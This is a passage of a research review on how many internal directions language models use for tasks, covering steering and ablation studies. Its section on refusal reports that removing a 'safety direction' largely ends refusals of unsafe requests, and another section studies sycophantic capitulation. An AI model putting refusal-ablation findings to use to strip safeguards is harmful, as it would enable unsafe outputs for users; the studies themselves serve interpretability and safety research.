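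| Task | Directions kept | Share kept | KL divergence | Accuracy, masked and full model | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | About 3,200 | 8.68% | 0.21 | 70% and 79% | 77% |
| Later year | About 1,800 | 4.79% | 0.23 | Not reported | 33% |
| Pronoun | About 1,200 | 3.19% | 0.13 | 75% and 77% | 86% |

The masks are sparse, but more than a thousand directions for choosing between "he" and "she" is too many to call a few. Exact match on years is low, but this is less of a concern because many later years are correct, so the model can switch from one to another without making a mistake. Still, its predictions changed about as much as on IOI, as measured by KL divergence.

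The masked model also uses information from directions that the mask switches off. In the matrices that determine what heads copy and what MLPs compute, these directions take their values from a similar prompt with a different answer, so they can still supply what the two prompts have in common, such as grammar and the kind of word that should come next. The kept directions are therefore sufficient for the difference between the prompts, but not for the whole task.

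These counts can't be compared with the 73 dimensions in Llama-3-8B, because Ahmad, Joshi and Modi count directions in every matrix of the network, while Tang and colleagues count directions of the state at one token in one layer. Hundreds of singular directions in different heads could write along the same residual-stream direction.

The pronoun task shows that a direction can seem relevant to a task without helping the model do it. One direction in layer 11 has a large singular value and raises the scores of "her", "she" and "herself". But its average coefficient was 0.755 in prompts that called for "he" and 0.774 in prompts that called for "she". Because these averages are nearly equal, the direction can't help the model choose between "he" and "she", and the mask gave it a weight close to zero.

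Other directions do distinguish the prompts. For the gender directions that the mask had kept, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi replaced each coefficient with its average from prompts of the opposite gender, then added the resulting change to the state after the last layer. This turned 83.5% of "he" predictions into "she", but only 4.7% of "she" predictions into "he". The average logit difference moved about two-thirds of the way to the opposite answer in the "he" prompts and about one-third of the way in the "she" prompts. Switching every "she" prediction required multiplying the singular values by five, which takes the coefficients well beyond their usual range.

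### Dictionaries and feature circuits

Researchers can also use the known structure of a task to choose the directions. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) described each IOI prompt by three attributes: the name that appears once, the repeated name and the order in which the two names first appear. They used labelled prompts to compute a vector for each value of each attribute, and called the set of vectors a supervised dictionary. When they replaced activations in the IOI circuit with combinations of these vectors, GPT-2 small could still do the task. Swapping one name's vector for another's changed the model's behaviour as intended.

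By this measure, a single prompt needs very few directions, about one per attribute. The task as a whole needs many more, because each name has its own vector. A task can therefore be low-rank on each prompt without being low-rank across the whole set of prompts.

SAEs found interpretable features but controlled the model less well than the supervised dictionary, whether they were trained on IOI prompts or on general text. The SAEs trained on IOI prompts could edit an attribute by changing fewer features than those trained on general text.

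Makelov and colleagues also found two problems with counting SAE features to estimate how many directions a task uses. If two attributes are present and one has a slightly larger magnitude, the SAE may learn only that one, which makes the count too low. The SAE may also split an attribute with only two values, such as the order of the names, into many features with no clear meaning, which makes the count too high.

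*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) uses SAE features to map how Pythia-70M makes a verb agree with its subject. In "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has" even though another noun comes between the subject and the verb. Marks, Rager and colleagues estimated how much each feature at each token affects this choice and kept those whose effect exceeded a threshold. They set everything else to its average value and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained.

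Fewer than 100 nodes (features and error terms) explained most of the model's performance, whereas about 1,500 neurons were needed to explain half of it. But the circuits are larger than the node count suggests. The researchers left the first two layers intact, because features there tend to respond to specific words and might not carry over to new sentences. The nodes also include the SAEs' errors, the parts of a state that the features fail to reproduce, and each error is an entire vector rather than a single direction. When the researchers removed the errors in the residual stream, performance collapsed.

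The evidence that these features are necessary is stronger. Removing only a few nodes from the full model eliminated its ability to choose the correct verb, even with every error term left in place. It took the removal of hundreds of neurons to have the same effect.

For sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", Marks and colleagues raised the threshold until the circuit was small enough to label by hand. The resulting circuit has 69 nodes and accounts for 19% of the model's performance. Some of its features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, some mark the boundaries of the clause between subject and verb, and others promote the matching verb form.

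## Do behaviours such as refusing or giving way depend on one direction?

Most of the tasks so far have a right answer. Researchers have also looked for directions that underlie chat model behaviours, such as refusing a request or giving up a correct answer when the user objects. For several of these behaviours, they found directions that predict what the model will do, but changing the state along those directions did not always change the behaviour.

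### Eleven kinds of refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, reported that one direction mediates refusal in each of 13 chat models. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found cones of directions that mediate refusal. A cone contains every weighted sum of a set of directions in which no weight is negative.

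Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, asked whether a model uses the same direction whatever its reason for refusing. They sorted requests into eleven groups. Some contain unsafe requests, such as those for hate speech. Others contain requests that leave out necessary information, need abilities the model lacks or treat the model as a person. One contains harmless requests that merely look unsafe. For each group, they computed a difference in means between its requests and ordinary harmless ones.

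In a Gemma model, directions for different groups of requests mostly had cosine similarities of 0.4–0.6, and a few pairs were nearly perpendicular. Sampling error can't explain the differences, because directions estimated from separate samples of the same group had average similarities of 0.96–0.99. The directions for unsafe requests were closer to one another than to the directions for incomplete or impossible ones.

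Yet adding any of the eleven directions had much the same effect. The researchers chose test prompts so that the unmodified models refused half of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones. Strongly adding any of the directions made Gemma refuse at least 92% of both kinds. The one clear exception across the three models tested was the direction for incomplete requests, which left Qwen's refusal rates at about 50%.

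A push this strong makes differences between directions hard to see. At a weaker setting, Gemma refused 47–71% of harmless prompts when pushed along the four directions for incomplete, impossible and similar requests, and 96–100% when pushed along the other seven. The directions therefore seem to act on the same control over refusal, but some raise refusal more than others for a given push.

The directions did change the reasons given for refusing. Joad and colleagues took harmful requests that Gemma already refused, steered the model along each direction, and classified the resulting refusals. With the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, the reason given in every refusal was the model's own nature or abilities. With the direction for incomplete requests, the reason given in 76% of the responses was that the request was unclear. The pattern was weaker in Llama, where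 several of the non-safety directions produced a mixture of reasons.

Removing the safety direction did not end every refusal, and its effect also differed between kinds of refusal. Refusals of unsafe requests largely disappeared, but roughly 30–50% of refusals in the non-safety groups remained. The size of the effect depends heavily on the test. On a common pool of requests from all eleven groups, removing the same direction ended only 2–14% of refusals.

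### How one control can serve several representations

Suppose a state has three numbers. The first determines whether the model refuses, the second is active only in safety refusals, and the third only in refusals of incomplete requests. The safety direction could then be (0.707, 0.707, 0) and the incomplete-request direction (0.707, 0, 0.707). Their cosine similarity is 0.5, in the middle of the range found in Gemma.

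Adding four times either direction raises the first number by 2.8, so both make refusal equally likely. They differ only in what they add to the second and third numbers, which could affect the wording.

Unlike steering, removing a direction can affect the two kinds of refusal differently. If a safety refusal has the state (2, 2, 0), removing the safety direction leaves (0, 0, 0), and nothing favours refusing any more. If a refusal of an incomplete request has the state (2, 0, 2), removing the same direction leaves (1, −1, 2). The first number has only halved, so the model may still refuse. A model could therefore have both a single control for refusal and several distinct representations of it. We expect steering to reveal the control and removal to reveal the differences between the representations.

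Joad and colleagues found some evidence for a shared part using sparse autoencoders (SAEs). For each of the eleven groups, they listed the 1,000 features whose activity differed most between refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones. About 880 features appeared in all the lists. But an SAE activates few of its features at any one token, so lists this long may include many features that barely distinguish refusals from answers.

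It is also unclear how far these directions represent refusing itself. Researchers usually find them by comparing harmful requests that the model refuses with harmless requests that it answers, so the groups differ in harmfulness as well as in the response. When Joad and colleagues compared refused and answered requests that were all harmless, the resulting direction had a cosine similarity of only about 0.10 with the usual one. The usual direction may therefore largely represent harmfulness, which normally leads the model to refuse.

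### Changing one behaviour changes others

If several behaviours share a component, changing one behaviour should affect the others. Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (June 2026) tested this in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* with five categories of refusal, such as requests involving copyright or deception. For each category, they found a rank-2 subspace, removed it and measured the change in the log odds of the model choosing "REFUSE" over "COMPLY". The table shows the average absolute change.

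| Model | Same category | Other categories | Random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 4.06 | 3.71 | 0.013 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5.03 | 4.73 | 0.025 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.11 | 2.99 | 0.021 |

Removing a category's subspace affected the other categories almost as much as the category itself. The effects were large, since a change of 4 in the log odds multiplies or divides the odds by about 55. They were 147 to 319 times as large as the effects of removing random subspaces of the same rank, so removing two random dimensions would not have produced them.

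The effects were often lopsided. Removing one category's subspace could strongly affect a second category, while removing the second's barely affected the first. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to how closely each subspace aligns with the model's final choice between refusing and complying. Their results on requests from earlier studies fit that explanation. In Gemma, removing one subspace lowered the log odds of refusal by 3.7–4.2 in all eight categories, and removing another raised them by 0.5–0.9 in all eight. Because the result depended mainly on which subspace was removed and very little on the type of request, this looks more like interference with a shared decision than like eight separate behaviours affecting one another.

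Some spillover between categories is likely because Sharma and colleagues built the subspaces by telling the model to comply in one prompt and refuse in the other, and the subspaces they removed still included any part that tracks this choice. Removing fewer directions helped a little. At one layer in Gemma, removing a single direction changed the log odds by 2.1 in its own category and 1.2 in others. Removing three changed them by 4.2 and 5.1, so the effect was larger in the other categories than in the intended one.

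Overlap between subspaces poorly predicted which categories would interact. After the researchers removed the part related to the final choice, the rank correlation between overlap and effect size was 0.46 in Llama, 0.31 in Mistral and 0.16 in Gemma. Wollschläger and colleagues found that even perpendicular directions can affect each other when researchers intervene on them.

Sharma and colleagues tested whether intervening on one kind of refusal affects other kinds. In a separate experiment, they did the same for agreement with false statements on different topics. They did not test whether removing a refusal subspace changes agreement. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) covers a much wider range of behaviours. Steering one behaviour changed an average of about 22 to 33 others, depending on which of three models was tested, and 33–50% of the pairs tested showed a reliable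 effect. In Gemma-3-4B, steering how much initiative the model took affected 36 other behaviours, while steering its detection of harmful intent affected nine. Steering along random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007, far below the smallest effect the study could detect.

### Giving up a correct answer

Capitulation is a form of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. A model capitulates when it answers correctly, then switches to a wrong answer after the user objects without giving evidence. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, looked for a direction behind capitulation in eight models. They published their hypotheses and pass marks before collecting data, so they could not adjust the criteria to fit the results.

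The models answered 568 trivia questions and then received an objection. Some objections only expressed doubt, while others appealed to an expert, to the user's feelings or to what other people think. The researchers wrote five versions of each type so that the results would not depend on one particular wording. Another language model judged whether the final answer was correct.

To find the direction, Aamir and Bin Adil compared the model's states when it gave way with its states when it held firm on the same question. This prevents the direction from simply separating hard questions from easy ones. They then tested the direction on questions left out of the fitting, requiring a ranking score of at least 0.70 and clearly above the score from shuffled labels.

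They had reason to be strict because, in their earlier study of two small models, *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a direction scored 0.81 on the examples used to fit it but no better than chance on new ones.

The table gives each model's score at its best layer. For three models, it also gives how much removing the direction at every layer changed the share of correct answers the model gave up, with a 95% confidence interval.

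| Model | Ranking score | Change after removal, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.678 | Not tested |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.617 | Not tested |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.720 | Not tested |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.569 | Not tested |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.655 | Not tested |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |

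Only the three models with at least 7 billion parameters had a usable direction. A weak method is unlikely to explain the failures in the smaller models, because the same procedure perfectly separated prompts with an objection from prompts without one in all eight models.

Qwen2.5-7B gave up 17.8% of its correct answers with the direction intact and 13.0% with it removed. Removal prevented about a quarter of the cases, so this model's capitulation depends partly on the direction. The rest could come from other directions, or later components could have compensated for some of the loss (self-repair). In Llama-3.1-8B, whose score was only 0.01 above the pass mark, removal had no detectable effect, and the interval excludes a reduction as large as Qwen's.

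Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that a direction matters to the model's behaviour only if it clears the pass mark comfortably. They tested only three models, which is too few to establish this, and postponed the test on the 14-billion-parameter model because of its cost. They also treat Qwen2.5-1.5B as a control that showed no effect, but the interval for its result includes a fall of 4.8 points, so the direction could matter as much there as in Qwen2.5-7B. Removing a random direction from Qwen2.5-7B would have been a better control, because it would have tested whether removing any direction at all makes that model hold firm more often.

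The direction may also partly reflect the wording of the objection. Each model received each type of objection only once per question, so whenever it gave way to one objection and resisted another on the same question, the two were of different types. To check for this, the researchers fitted a separate direction for each type. In Qwen2.5-7B, the similarities between these directions ranged from 0.10 to 0.50. These values are far too high for unrelated directions in such a large space, but low enough to allow for differences between types.

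Removing a direction to stop a model from giving way could also stop it from correcting mistakes. After an objection, Qwen2.5-7B corrected 19.4% of its wrong answers and dropped 18.3% of its right ones. An intervention that simply stopped it from changing its answers would prevent both.

Other studies of sycophancy reach different conclusions about where in the model it is located. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) describes work in which a small set of attention heads predicted whether a model would give way, and steering reduced how often it did. Aamir and Bin Adil searched every head in their models and found no evidence that any carried a signal missing from the residual stream, but they used different prompts and measured at a different position. The studies may also concern different behaviours, since agreeing with an opinion stated at the outset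 differs from retracting an answer.

More than one direction can reduce sycophancy. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) used vectors for roles the model can play, which were not extracted from examples of sycophancy. They reduced sycophancy about as well as a vector made to do so, although they pointed in largely different directions from it. As with refusal, finding one direction that works doesn't show that it is the only one.

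### Asking a question instead of answering

Jalal-Kamali's direction for clarifying questions, used earlier to illustrate the testing method, had a much larger effect. Models differ sharply in how often they ask such questions. Given the same 100 awkward requests, Claude Opus 4.7 asked a clarifying question 60 times and Llama-3.3-70B 42 times, while none of the other four models did so more than five times.

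Removing the direction turned 32 of Llama's 44 clarifying questions into other kinds of response and only two other responses into clarifying questions, a net reduction of about two thirds. Removing a random direction had little effect. The net reduction for capitulation in Qwen2.5-7B was about a quarter.

Modest pushes also worked. A push about a quarter as long as the state lowered the rate from 40% to 16% when applied one way and raised it to 50% when applied the other way. Together with the removal results, this is good evidence that Llama normally uses the direction.

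The direction also predicted the response better than the capitulation direction did, with ranking scores of 0.89 and 0.96 on new prompts. That fits Aamir and Bin Adil's suggestion that better detectors give more control.

### Perfect detection without control

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) provide a counterexample in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*. They asked Gemma 2 2B about real and invented things, with questions such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?". From layer 5 on, a probe separated the two perfectly, with a ranking score of 1.000. Yet the model made up an answer to about 70% of the questions about invented things.

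The difference in means between the two groups also separated them perfectly. But adding more of this direction caused the model to make up answers more often. It should have made up fewer if it used this direction to decide whether to admit ignorance.

Galeone and colleagues built a second detector from the token vectors in the model's output matrix. They averaged the vectors for words that begin cautious replies, such as "Unfortunately", and subtracted the average for words that begin confident ones. This direction detected invented things about as well as the first detector, and adding it cut made-up answers from about 70% to about 40%. As a reference for control, they used a third direction, built the same way from words used to decline or comply. Its cosine similarity was 0.12 with the cautious-word detector and −0.06 with the difference in means.

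For comparison, they studied whether the model wraps data in code fences, the rows of backticks that mark a block of code. The state's coefficient along a single direction showed whether the model would use fences, and adding that same direction to the last six layers removed them every time. The direction was the output vector for an opening brace minus the one for the backticks. None of 100 random directions had any effect, nor did any of ten directions built from irrelevant pairs of tokens. The effect is specific but unsurprising, since the direction comes from the output matrix and the researchers added it just before the output.

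The two behaviours differ less than the paper's title suggests, because the cautious-word detector did reduce made-up answers. The researchers tried to improve it by rotating it 15 degrees towards the reference direction. On a new set of questions about invented treaties, dates and similar details, the share the model declined to answer rose from 13% to 60%, and it wrongly declined only one of 55 questions about real things. It is unclear how much the rotation itself helped, because on an earlier set of 20 questions the model declined 17 with the original detector and 18 with the rotated one. Galeone and colleagues give the random-direction result only for code fences, so it is harder to judge how specific the other effects are.

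Galeone and colleagues tested whether the angle between a detector and a controlling direction predicts whether steering will work, and concluded that it does not. For code fences, the difference in means between fenced and unfenced outputs was nearly perpendicular to the direction that controls fencing, as it was for invented things. Many directions can separate the same two groups, and the two detectors of invented things had a similarity of only 0.11.

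### When a readable direction also controls

Whether a direction separates two groups of inputs and whether steering along it changes the output depend on different quantities. Let d be the direction, Δ the difference between the groups' average states, and w the gradient of the output, as in the analysis of learned directions. The direction separates the groups if d·Δ is large compared with the variation within each group. Steering along it changes the output if w·d is large. Removing it shrinks the difference in the model's behaviour between the two groups only if d·Δ and w·d are both large, because the direction contributes (d·Δ)(w·d) to that difference.

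For example, let Δ = (4, 1, 0) and w = (0, 1, 1), with equal variation along every direction within each group:

| Direction | Difference it reads, d·Δ | Effect of adding it, w·d | Its part in the normal difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first direction detects the groups very well but has no effect on the output. The second steers the model even though it carries no information about the groups. Only the third does both, though it detects the groups less well than the first. The difference in means, scaled to length 1, is (0.97, 0.24, 0). It detects the groups best of all but has only about a quarter of the third direction's steering effect, because the groups differ mostly in something that doesn't affect the output.

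Real cases resemble each of these patterns. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports probes that detected false answers in models of several designs and sizes, but steering along the probes' directions corrected none of the answers. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) reports readable directions for how a model expresses empathy. These gave at most partial control, even when the researchers added or removed them at every layer, so it is less likely that the intervention was too weak. The sentiment direction had a strong effect under similar treatment.

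Conversely, a low probe score doesn't prove that a direction is useless for steering. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), function vectors could make most of six models name the colour of an object, with 48–90% accuracy, but no decoder tested could recover the task from the residual stream better than a control decoder.

How researchers estimate a direction also matters. A probe can rely on whatever separates the groups with the least noise, even if later layers don't use it. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) compared several directions of equal length for steering Llama-3.1-70B away from running code on maths problems. The probe's direction separated the two kinds of state perfectly but reduced tool use far less than the difference in means did. The model's average tool use was 1.24 with the probe's direction, 0.24 with the difference in means,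 and 1.76 with the direction from a probe trained on shuffled labels.

The difference in means is a better guide when the groups differ in little besides the behaviour. In the experiment with invented things, the researchers grouped prompts by what they asked about, and the model might represent an unfamiliar name in many ways that have nothing to do with declining to answer. Jalal-Kamali grouped prompts by how the model responded, and that direction gave strong control. But grouping by response isn't enough on its own. Aamir and Bin Adil also did this, and compared cases on the same question, but found an effect in only one of the three models they tested.

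## How many directions does a model use on ordinary text?

Most of the experiments so far used one narrow set of prompts and compared a few possible answers. On ordinary text, a model must choose from its whole vocabulary at every token, and it may need a rule of grammar at one token and a date at the next. We therefore can't infer from the small subspaces found for narrow tasks how many directions a model uses to predict ordinary text.

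The number of directions varies widely depending on whether researchers count the directions that contain most of the variance in the residual-stream states, the sparse autoencoder (SAE) features active at one token, or the directions whose removal makes predictions worse.

### From two directions to several hundred

Variance measures how much the states differ from their average. Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, applied PCA to GPT-2's states on Wikipedia text. After block 3, two of the 768 directions accounted for 90% of the variance.

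Researchers largely choose how many SAE features are active at each token when they train the SAE. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) compared SAEs with 10, 200, 750 and 2,000 active features per token at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. At 10 and 2,000, the features seemed to mix several correlated properties, while 200 looked about right. At 750, some features became cleaner and others more mixed, so there may be no single correct number. Different features are active at different tokens, so a model with 200 active at a time could use thousands of directions over a page.

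The third count uses the prediction loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over a text. The loss is measured in nats, and a rise of 0.69 nats halves that probability. Salfati kept only GPT-2's highest-variance directions in blocks 3 to 8 and measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss.

| Directions kept | Share of variance | Perplexity | Rise in loss, in nats |
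|---|---|---|---|
| All 768 | 100% | 47 | 0 |
| 256 | About 99.9% | 145 | 1.13 |
| 64 | About 99% | 524 | 2.41 |
| 8 | About 95% | 3,441 | 4.29 |

Discarding 512 of GPT-2's directions, which together held about 0.1% of the variance, cut the typical probability of the right token to about a third of its original value. By this test, GPT-2 needs more than the 256 directions that remained to predict ordinary text. However, the damage may build up over six blocks, and the test doesn't show how many of the 512 discarded directions matter.

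### Why variance is a poor guide to importance

As with detection and steering, a direction can vary a lot without affecting the output much. Suppose one coefficient has a standard deviation of 10 and changes the output by 0.1 per unit, while another has a standard deviation of 1 and changes it by 2 per unit. The first accounts for 99% of their combined variance but typically changes the output by 1, compared with 2 for the second.

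Salfati measured the response by adding the same small amount of noise along each direction, and found it roughly uniform across all 768. He concludes that importance is spread widely, but that doesn't follow, because if the response were uniform, importance would be as concentrated as variance. The table above is better evidence for a wide spread. Averaging the response over tokens may hide directions that matter a great deal, but only at a few tokens.

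Some of the variance also comes from values that carry little information about the text. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* cites earlier findings of "massive activations", extremely large values that hardly depend on context. Researchers have linked such outliers to attention heads that attend to an uninformative token, usually the first, when their function isn't needed.

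But models need their high-variance directions. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* removed pairs of directions from the states at every layer of six models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Removing the two directions with the most variance raised the loss on ordinary text by 3.4 to 8.2 nats, while removing two random directions raised it by at most 0.2. For comparison, guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8 nats.

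The study also measured copying, meaning how much the loss falls when a sequence of random tokens repeats. To select a pair of directions for copying, it found the ten directions that attention heads and embeddings share most, then took the two most closely tied to position.

| Two directions removed | GPT-2, rise in loss | GPT-2, copying lost | Pythia-6.9B, rise in loss | Pythia-6.9B, copying lost |
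|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest variance | 7.0 | 87.4% | 8.2 | 84.5% |
| Selected for copying | 1.6 | 92.3% | 8.6 | 89.5% |
| Coordinates with the largest values | 4.2 | 57.5% | 8.4 | 36.5% |
| Random | 0.1 | 0.2% | 0.0 | 0.2% |

In GPT-2, removing the selected pair destroyed more of the copying than removing the highest-variance pair, and did much less damage to ordinary predictions. In Pythia-6.9B, removing either pair left the model barely able to predict text, so the loss of copying is weak evidence of a special copying subspace. The study also set coefficients to zero instead of their average, so some of the damage may come from deleting a large constant that later layers depend on.

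Variance also matters because MLPs seem to damp high-variance directions less, whether or not we can interpret them. *From Stories to Features* (2026) measured how MLPs respond to small pushes along about 1,000 directions. At block 22, the MLP shrank pushes along random directions by about 12%, but pushes along high-variance directions by only about 3%. Directions for recognisable concepts behaved like other directions with similar variance.

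### Perturbing four parts of the state

Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, tested whether the low-variance remainder matters in newer models. The study covered ten instruction-tuned models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Mixtral, Qwen and GPT-OSS families. It split each state into four parts:

| Part | Contents | Number of directions |
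|---|---|---|
| P | The output vector of the token the model is about to predict | 1 |
| D | The directions along which the rest of the state varies most between prompts | 2–12 |
| S | The directions with the next most variance | 4–16 |
| F | Everything else | Thousands |

Guda first changed one part at a time, at a single point about an eighth of the way through the network. The prompts were 14 questions with one-token answers, each worded 16 ways. Guda measured the effect as the KL divergence between the changed and original predictions, averaged over the ten models.

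| Change | KL divergence, in nats |
|---|---|
| Shuffle F's coordinates and flip signs at random, keeping its length | 2.846 |
| Halve F, keeping its direction | 0.047 |
| Rotate D at random | 0.052 |
| Rotate P | 0 |

All the changes to D and S had effects between 0.005 and 0.052 nats. The zero for P is not evidence about its importance, because P is a single direction and can't be rotated within itself.

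F has the largest effect mainly because it contains so many directions. In a model with 4,096 numbers per state, 2.846 nats spread over F is about 0.0007 per direction, while 0.052 nats spread over D's four or so directions is 0.013. Shuffling F also destroys much of the average state that all prompts share, along with any information F carries about the prompt. The result is good evidence that later layers need F to be roughly intact, but weak evidence that each of its thousands of directions carries something useful.

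The single change also understates D's effect, because later layers restored D. The change rotated D about 102 degrees from its original direction, but by the second-to-last layer D was back within two degrees of it in all seven models that don't use a mixture of experts.

Guda therefore repeated the rotation at every generated token, about 70% of the way through the network, while the models continued 80 short story openings. Guda then sorted the results by whether the text switched to another kind of writing, such as from a story to writing advice, or became incoherent.

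| Directions rotated | Number | Changed in kind | Incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 12 | 42.3% | 6.1% |
| S | 16 | 8.8% | 4.0% |
| Highest-variance directions in F | 33–51 | 6.5% | 9.0% |
| Random | 12 | 1.5% | 2.1% |

Rotating D changed the first generated token in 64% of cases, compared with 28% for S and 23% for the directions from F. D therefore has the most influence for its size, even though it is perpendicular to the output vector of the predicted token.

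The most damaging directions were in F, and Guda found them by tracking how F changes from one generated token to the next. Rotating 64 of them made 92.3% of the outputs incoherent. The random control subspace had rank 12, so it isn't a fair comparison for 64 directions. But in Mistral 7B the experiment used only ten directions, and at least 58.8% of outputs still failed. So a small subspace can be necessary for coherent text, though this test can't show that it is sufficient.

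### A subspace for position

A subspace can also matter for ordinary text even if it has only a small effect on the loss. *Attention Mean Fields* found five attention heads in GPT-2's early layers whose outputs depend on a token's position in the text. Together they write position mostly into a 20-dimensional subspace.

The researchers removed this position subspace from the five heads' outputs and left the rest of the residual stream alone. The loss rose by 0.0117 nats, which lowers the typical probability of the right token by about 1.2%. Removing a random 20-dimensional subspace from the same outputs raised the loss by 0.0011 nats. Removing the position subspace from the outputs of other heads in the same layer, which don't write position to that subspace, raised the loss by 0.0003 nats.

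The average hides large differences between kinds of token:

| Token to predict | Change in loss, in nats |
|---|---|
| Part of a number | +0.028 |
| Start of a word | +0.016 |
| Punctuation | +0.002 |
| Continuation of a word | −0.006 |

We would expect this if the model uses position to continue sequences such as numbered lists, but not to finish a word it has begun.

GPT-2 also adds a position vector to each token's embedding, and the experiment left that vector in place. The five heads write position mostly in other directions, so the state encodes position in two ways. The loss still rose, so the original vector can't fully replace what the heads write. It may replace part of it, in which case 0.0117 nats understates how much the model depends on position.

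### Features that are active almost everywhere

Position is useful at nearly every token, but SAE training favours features that are rarely active, so SAEs are poorly suited to representing it. They still learn some "dense" features, which are active on more than 10% of tokens. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) asked whether these features reflect something in the model or are a by-product of SAE training.

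Researchers removed the subspace spanned by the dense features from the layer 25 states of Gemma 2 2B, then trained a new SAE on what was left. It learned almost no dense features. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of rarer features, the new SAE learned dense ones again. The dense features therefore come from a particular subspace of the residual stream, though this test doesn't show that the model uses that subspace.

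Many dense features form pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. An SAE's activations can't be negative, so it needs two features to represent positive and negative values along a single line. Counting features can therefore overstate the number of directions.

Sun and colleagues found several kinds of dense feature:

- In early layers, some track the distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph, or separate nouns, verbs and other content words from the rest.
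- In the middle layers, some stay active over long stretches of text, but what they stand for changes. One pair at layer 12 separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another.
- In the last layers, some raise the scores of all tokens that start with a given letter.

Counting one meaning per direction doesn't work well for the middle-layer features, because their meanings seem to depend on context. When the researchers steered the model along pairs of these features, a judge model could usually match the new text to one of the two meanings the pair had in that context. When the judge had examples from other contexts instead, it called 53–80% of the results unclear.

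Other dense features lie partly in directions that the output matrix maps to nearly zero. These directions account for a substantial part of a state's length but hardly change any token's score directly. They can still affect predictions through the final normalisation. A large coefficient along one of them makes the state longer, so normalisation shrinks everything else and the scores move closer together. Removing one such feature's direction made the model's predictions more confident, and the effect shrank when the researchers held the normalisation fixed.

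Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense features. Some of the unexplained ones may be noisy mixtures of rarer features, and even the real dense features may not align with the directions the model uses.

### What removals and feature lists can miss

Under superposition, where features outnumber dimensions, removing one feature's direction also removes part of others. In the earlier example, "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" has the direction (0.6, 0.8). A happy text without a cat gives the state (0.6, 0.8). Removing the cat direction leaves (0, 0.8), which lowers the coefficient along the happy direction from 1 to 0.64.

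Related features tend to have more similar directions than random ones do, so removing a random subspace doesn't control for the overlap between them. A sentiment test may not detect damage to unrelated features, but on ordinary text all such damage adds to the loss. We therefore can't attribute the whole rise in loss to the feature we meant to remove. Breaking the loss down by kind of token, as in the position experiment, helps to check how much of the rise comes from that feature.

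Removing a subspace can also leave some of the target information behind. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) fitted subspaces to the differences between languages and removed those subspaces from models' states on maths problems. This disrupted a classifier trained on the original states, but a new classifier trained on the altered states could still identify the language. The models' states therefore contain information about language outside the fitted subspaces, though the models may not use it there.

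Lists of SAE features leave out the reconstruction error, but the verb-agreement circuits of Marks and colleagues did not work without it. An error with 10% of the state's squared length is almost a third as long as the state, and it can point in a different direction at every token.

Even a small SAE reconstruction error could matter, because SAEs mainly learn to reproduce whatever contributes most to a state's length. In GPT-2, directions with 0.1% of the variance lowered the loss by more than a nat.

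### Does a broader task need more directions?

Results on narrow tasks suggest that a model uses more directions when a task covers a wider range of possibilities. One direction was often enough to choose between two answers, choosing among twenty names took up to 16, and the subspace for 34 factual relations had 73 dimensions. But these figures come from different models, layers and methods.

Guda compared narrow and broad prompts in the same models, using the participation ratio to count directions. If the variances along perpendicular directions are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, the ratio is (Σλ)²/Σλ². Four equal variances give 4, while variances of 9 and 1 give about 1.2, because one direction has 90% of the variance.

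For part D, the ratio averaged 4.0 on the questions with one-token answers and 13.6 on 96 story openings. It was higher on the story openings in all ten models, where it ranged from 5.9 to 23.4. The ratio did not rise with the size of the state. On the story openings, it was 9.3 in Llama 8B and 10.7 in Llama 70B, whose states have twice as many numbers.

This is good evidence that states vary in more directions when the prompts are more varied, but weaker evidence that the models need those directions. Story openings differ in subject and style, which adds variance even where it doesn't affect the next token. D also contains only the directions with the most variance, and Salfati's results show how much that can leave out. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would involve broadening one task in steps, in one model, and finding the smallest subspace at each step that has the same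 effect as the whole state.

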